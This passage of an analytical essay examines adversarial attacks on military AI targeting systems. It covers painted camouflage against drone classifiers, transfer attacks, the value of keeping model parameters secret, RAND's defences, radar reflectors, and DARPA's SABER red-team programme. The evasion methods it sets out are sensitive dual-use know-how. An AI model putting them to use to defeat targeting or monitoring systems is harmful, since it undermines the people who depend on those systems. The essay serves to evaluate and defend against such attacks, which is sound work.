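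In a mixed convoy, the paint on one truck can change the risk to the next. A drone that overlooks a striped truck may hit the plain one behind it instead. In the extreme case, the striped trucks' rate falls to 15%, the plain trucks' rate rises to 25%, and the convoy loses as many trucks as before. The test would need only about 250 trips per group to detect this gap. The result would correctly show that the paint influences which truck the drone chooses, but the army would be wrong to expect fewer losses from painting every truck. The opposite can also happen if a plain truck draws a drone to the convoy and its operator then picks out a striped one by eye. Comparing the total losses of mixed and all-plain convoys would reveal both effects, but it would again require the larger sample.

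Counting attacks instead of hits reduces the required sample further. When a trial can't recruit enough patients, Hickey and colleagues suggest choosing an outcome that produces more events. If half of all diving drones miss, then drones attack plain trucks on 40% of trips and painted ones on 30%, and the sample falls from 900 to about 360. The army can usually spot the misses too. Counting attacks also measures the paint's effect more directly, since paint affects whether a drone dives and should have less influence on whether it then hits.

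Stopping early saves trips when the paint is very good or very bad, but the army has to plan for it. An officer who checks the results ten times during the trial and accepts the first difference that passes the usual 5% test has about a 19% chance of concluding that useless paint works.

An army might not need this much certainty. The usual thresholds come from fields such as medicine, where approving a useless drug is costly, whereas paint is cheap. Suppose the army runs 100 trips per group and adopts whichever option lost fewer trucks. If the true loss rates are 20% and 15%, it will choose correctly about 82% of the time, or 72% with the faulty reports. That would be a reasonable way to choose between two patterns of similar price, but a riskier way to decide whether to paint at all, because trucks with stripes that Ukraine's software has learned to look for would be lost more often than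 plain green ones.

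## Whether keeping the model secret protects its owner

An army that can't test its paint on the enemy's software, and needs hundreds of trips to judge the paint on the road, works slowly and often makes mistakes. This protects the model's owner, but people disagree about how far the owner should rely on it. Some think the owner should preserve the attacker's ignorance by guarding the model, its training data and the details of its design. Others think the owner should judge the system as if the enemy already had a copy.

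### Two assumptions about the enemy

Zhang and colleagues mildly support the first view. They advise the US Department of Defense to deny enemies information about its AI systems, above all model parameters and training data, because attackers who lack these details must put more resources into building a surrogate. They concede in a note that such details helped the attacker only slightly in their own test, where full knowledge lowered the classifier's accuracy by just ten more points. They want owners to weigh the burden of secrecy against a gain of that size.

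The second view comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist working in Paris, wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the system falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can easily change it. Armies lose equipment, so the enemy will sooner or later learn a secret mechanism, possibly without its designer finding out.

Machine learning researchers have their own reasons to adopt a similar rule. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences against adversarial attacks and found that seven worked by making the gradient hard to calculate. Their attacks, tailored to each defence, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. A defence that survives an attacker who doesn't understand it may still fail against one who does.

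Replacing a stolen model restores only part of its owner's protection, because perturbations made with a surrogate whose parameters are entirely different can still transfer to the replacement. A model's parameters are a little like a cipher key, in that they are secret numbers the owner can replace, but with a good cipher even a nearly correct key reveals nothing.

An owner can follow both rules at once by guarding the model and also testing it against a fully informed attacker. The views conflict when the owner has to decide which test result to plan on. Let k be the chance that the attacker has a working copy, A₀ the model's accuracy under attack if it doesn't, and A₁ the accuracy if it does. The expected accuracy is

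(1 − k)A₀ + kA₁.

The table applies this to RAND's classifier and to one of the deepfake detectors that Korgialas and colleagues attacked. They fooled that detector 44% of the time without access to it. The table's 100% rate for attacks with access is an assumption.

| Chance that the attacker has the model | RAND's classifier | Deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 56% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
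| 50% | 13% | 28% |
| 100% | 8% | 0% |

Secrecy hardly matters in RAND's column, so the owner might as well assume that the enemy knows everything about the model. In the other column, secrecy accounts for more than half of the detector's performance, so the owner has to estimate k. Ukrainian officials found unencrypted software in recovered drones, so k is probably high for some weapons.

Keeping a model secret gives little protection against crude changes of appearance, such as stripes painted on a truck, because the attacker doesn't use a model to make them. It is more useful to keep secret whether the training pictures already include striped trucks.

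### What RAND's defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence against theft that they call shelved models. The owner splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one of them. If the owner learns that the enemy has stolen that model's parameters, it discards the model and deploys the next. The enemy then has to rely on transfer, meaning that attacks built on the stolen model must also work on its replacement.

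The drawback of splitting the training data among several models is that each learns from less. An attacker with no knowledge of the target cut the accuracy of RAND's model trained on all the pictures to 18%, and that of three models trained on a third of the pictures each to between 10% and 12%, about the level of random guessing.

Theft would have left the full model with 8% accuracy, so its expected accuracy is 18 − 10k percent, where k is the probability of theft. Three spares at about 11% do better only if k is above 70%. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that numerous weaker models may be advisable only when a white-box attack is highly likely. The calculation favors the spares because it assumes that the owner notices the theft immediately, and that the stolen model is no better as a surrogate for the other spares than one the enemy trained itself.

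The owner might do just as well by training on all the data and, if the model is stolen, training a new one from scratch on the same pictures. The enemy would then be in roughly the position of one of RAND's attackers, which had the training data and the architecture but not the parameters. That attacker left the classifier with 10%, about the same as the spares. Training on all the data also gives the owner a stronger model until the theft. Either way, the enemy can also recover drones carrying the replacement.

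In RAND's other defence, the owner shuffles the pixels of every picture in a secret order and trains the model on the shuffled versions. If an attacker computes a perturbation without knowing the order, the shuffling scatters it across the picture. Zhang and colleagues report that this made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but they don't say by how much.

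Shuffling also makes the model less accurate, because it breaks up the local patterns that convolutional networks rely on. Accuracy fell by 20 percent, which means from 73% to 53% if the figure is in percentage points, or to about 58% if it is a relative drop. This loss occurs even when nobody has tampered with the pictures.

Suppose shuffling stopped attacks completely, and a share q of the pictures carried an attack by someone who knows nothing about the model. Without shuffling, average accuracy would be 73 − 55q percent, so shuffling would improve it only if q were above 27% or 36%, depending on which meaning of "20 percent" is right. Few drones are likely to fly over roads where a third of the objects carry a working adversarial pattern.

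The shuffling order is closer to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense than the parameters are, because a wrong guess is nearly useless to an attacker. But the owner has to retrain the model to change the order, and the drone has to carry the order on its computer. Anyone who can read the model from a wreck can probably read the order too, and use it to calculate the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. The owner can enlarge and shrink each picture, run a separate model at each scale and combine their answers. Because a patch has one physical size, Zhang and colleagues think it is extremely unlikely to fool the models at every scale. Knowing about the defence would help only an attacker who could design a pattern that works at all the scales. Running several models takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone. Owners without enough of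 it could use a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale, so that the attacker needs an enormous patch.

### Who sees a failure first

An owner that can repair its model quickly has less need to hide it. RAND's best example is a test with imaging radar, which builds a picture from the echoes of many pulses sent by a moving aircraft. A corner reflector, made of three metal faces at right angles, returns the pulses strongly and appears as a bright spot. In that test, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, then simulated a reflector about 30 centimetres wide in the middle of each vehicle.

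| Radar images | Detector's mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

A secret model would not have prevented the fall to 32%, because anyone can put a reflector on a vehicle without knowing the model. The team also tried to use the model to find the best places for three reflectors, but the usual optimisation method got stuck on poor solutions. A brute-force search on a few images found that the reflectors worked best close together near one vehicle, which an attacker might have guessed without the model.

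The recovery to 56% is the best result the owner could expect, because Zhang and colleagues simulated the reflectors and tested the detector on the same tactic they had retrained it on. They expect that large enough reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, and retraining can't restore information that the radar never recorded. They still consider small reflectors a poor tactic, partly because the bright spots attract attention and could prompt the owner to send a camera.

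The owner has to notice the problem before it can retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and loading new software takes only hours, but they call the time needed to detect the attack "highly variable". It depends on luck, how often people make spot checks and statistical alerts. The researchers draw on the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which an army gained an advantage by quickly recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrawing it and issuing another.

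Decoys are easy for the owner to notice because a false detection goes to a person for review or draws a weapon. Each one the owner identifies is a new training example. When the software overlooks a truck, nothing alerts the owner. In RAND's scenario, people review only positive detections, so nobody would look at the misses.

Suppose cameras film n objects a day that the software misses, and analysts recheck a share s of the video in which it found nothing. If they recognise every object they see, they find the first one after an average of 1/(ns) days. The figures below are invented.

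| What the software overlooks | Sightings | Share of video rechecked | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks on a busy road | 20 a day | 1% | 5 days |
| Striped trucks on a busy road | 20 a day | 0.1% | 50 days |
| One hidden missile launcher | 1 a week | 1% | About 2 years |

With 20 painted and 20 plain trucks a day, the truck army in the previous section needed 45 days to detect a moderate effect. An owner who rechecks 1% of its video would detect the effect much sooner. At 0.1%, both sides would detect it at about the same time. For the launcher, neither side is likely to learn anything soon, and a pattern that works could keep working for years. An owner whose drones have no modem gets no video back, so it can't recheck for misses.

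Other sensors can shorten the wait, for example if a radar tracks a vehicle where the camera's software detects only an empty road, but the owner's software has to keep the conflicting readings. Zhang and colleagues describe how an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, and so lost much of the information it needed.

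The owner can also track the total number of detections. If software that normally flags 200 trucks a day on a road suddenly flags 120, something may be hiding trucks from it, or there may be fewer trucks. The owner therefore faces a confounding problem similar to the truck crew's.

### What official tests assume

A committee that advised the US Air Force on testing AI was inclined to trust secrecy to protect a model. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the committee's National Academies report, states that existing research considers attacks that need "unimpeded access" to the model, and that the normal protections of deployed Air Force systems make such attacks unlikely to be practical.

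Later in the chapter, the committee qualifies this finding, noting that even attacks that need full access might succeed through transfer from a more accessible model. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that transfer is weak. It also relies mainly on network protections, such as checking who logs in and separating the training data from other systems. These work for a model on an air base server, but not for one aboard a drone that lands intact in enemy territory.

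The committee wanted research on two kinds of enemy, one that breaks into the network and one that stays outside it and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. It warned that the second kind could influence the model's training, because an owner who retrains on battlefield pictures is using scenes the enemy can arrange. Retraining, the remedy in RAND's radar test, is therefore risky even if the parameters stay secret.

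It also suggested "battle reserve" models without describing them. Presumably an air force would keep these out of service until it needed them, so nobody could study them in advance. This seems a better use of secrecy than RAND's spares, since the owner could train the reserve model on all its data. The surprise would last until the enemy recovered a readable copy of the model or found a close enough surrogate.

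In March 2025, DARPA announced a programme to attack American military AI under realistic conditions, treating how much access to a model helps an attacker as an open question. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations, researchers had controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings, so their results might not apply to real operations. The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes the earlier research as a "large upper bound" on what attacks can do, and leaves open whether attacks achieve this in practice.

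SABER funds a red team, a group of experts who play the enemy. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides shown to potential contractors, describes two series of exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each series lasts nine months and has four experiments, the first of which sets a baseline with existing tools.

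The red team starts without passwords, hidden access to the sensors or the model's parameters, but the solicitation allows it to break into the system, extract the parameters and use them to improve another attack. The exercises can therefore measure both whether an attacker can get that information and how much it gains from having it. Neither a white-box test nor RAND's five fixed levels of knowledge could do both.

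DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it tells potential contractors that it will test white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. It doesn't define "hidden-box", but the question asked about "no box", so the term probably means no access at all. The team gets general information about the system beforehand and may receive a surrogate. It can't consult the system's owners during an exercise, but it learns from the results of each one. This is much better feedback on outcomes than a truck crew gets, so even the least informed SABER team would know more than the crew.

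The programme's main score could obscure the comparison. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. For the drone, the slides give the failure rate as the figure under attack, but Bastian presumably means the success rate, since using the failure rate would lower the score of a team that made more missions fail. The goal is to raise R to 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each series.

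Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.6, so R is 1.5. If the team learns to work faster and more cheaply, so that T and C fall to 0.4, R rises by 25% to 1.875 even though the drone fails no more often. To judge whether secrecy protects the owner, outsiders would need P reported separately for each level of access.

No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the operational risks as "largely unknown". The programme was meant to last 24 months, but the contractors may have started late. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports another contract, worth $3.9 million. The results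 may also stay classified, because DARPA runs SABER at the Secret level and has to approve anything participants want to publish.

### A test that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from several red teams attacking the same fielded system with the same budget but different information. One team would have the model's parameters, another only a surrogate, and a third only what an enemy could learn from public sources and wreckage. Some vehicles would carry arbitrary paint as a control. If the teams without the parameters did nearly as well as the team with them, the owner would gain little from secrecy and should spend its money on spot checks and retraining. If they did no better than arbitrary paint, encryption and reliable self-destruct charges would be very valuable.

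If the drone fails on 60% of its missions against the informed team and 30% against the uninformed one, about 42 flights against each are enough to detect the gap, by the same arithmetic as for the trucks. With failure rates of 50% and 40%, it would take about 390 flights against each. But flights against the same patch aren't independent tests of the team's knowledge. A team with no information may be lucky with one design, so each level of access needs several designs, preferably from different people.

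The test should also record when the owner notices each attack. Losing the model may do little lasting harm if the owner finds and counters an informed team's pattern within days, but even a modest gap between the teams' results could be serious if the pattern goes unnoticed for months.

Governments have good reasons not to publish the patterns or name the systems, partly because the enemy drones they hope to fool may have the same weaknesses. They could still publish the failure rates for each level of access without identifying the system. They could also run the comparison on a retired model, which would be less risky than testing a current one in public, though the retired model's successor may share its weaknesses.
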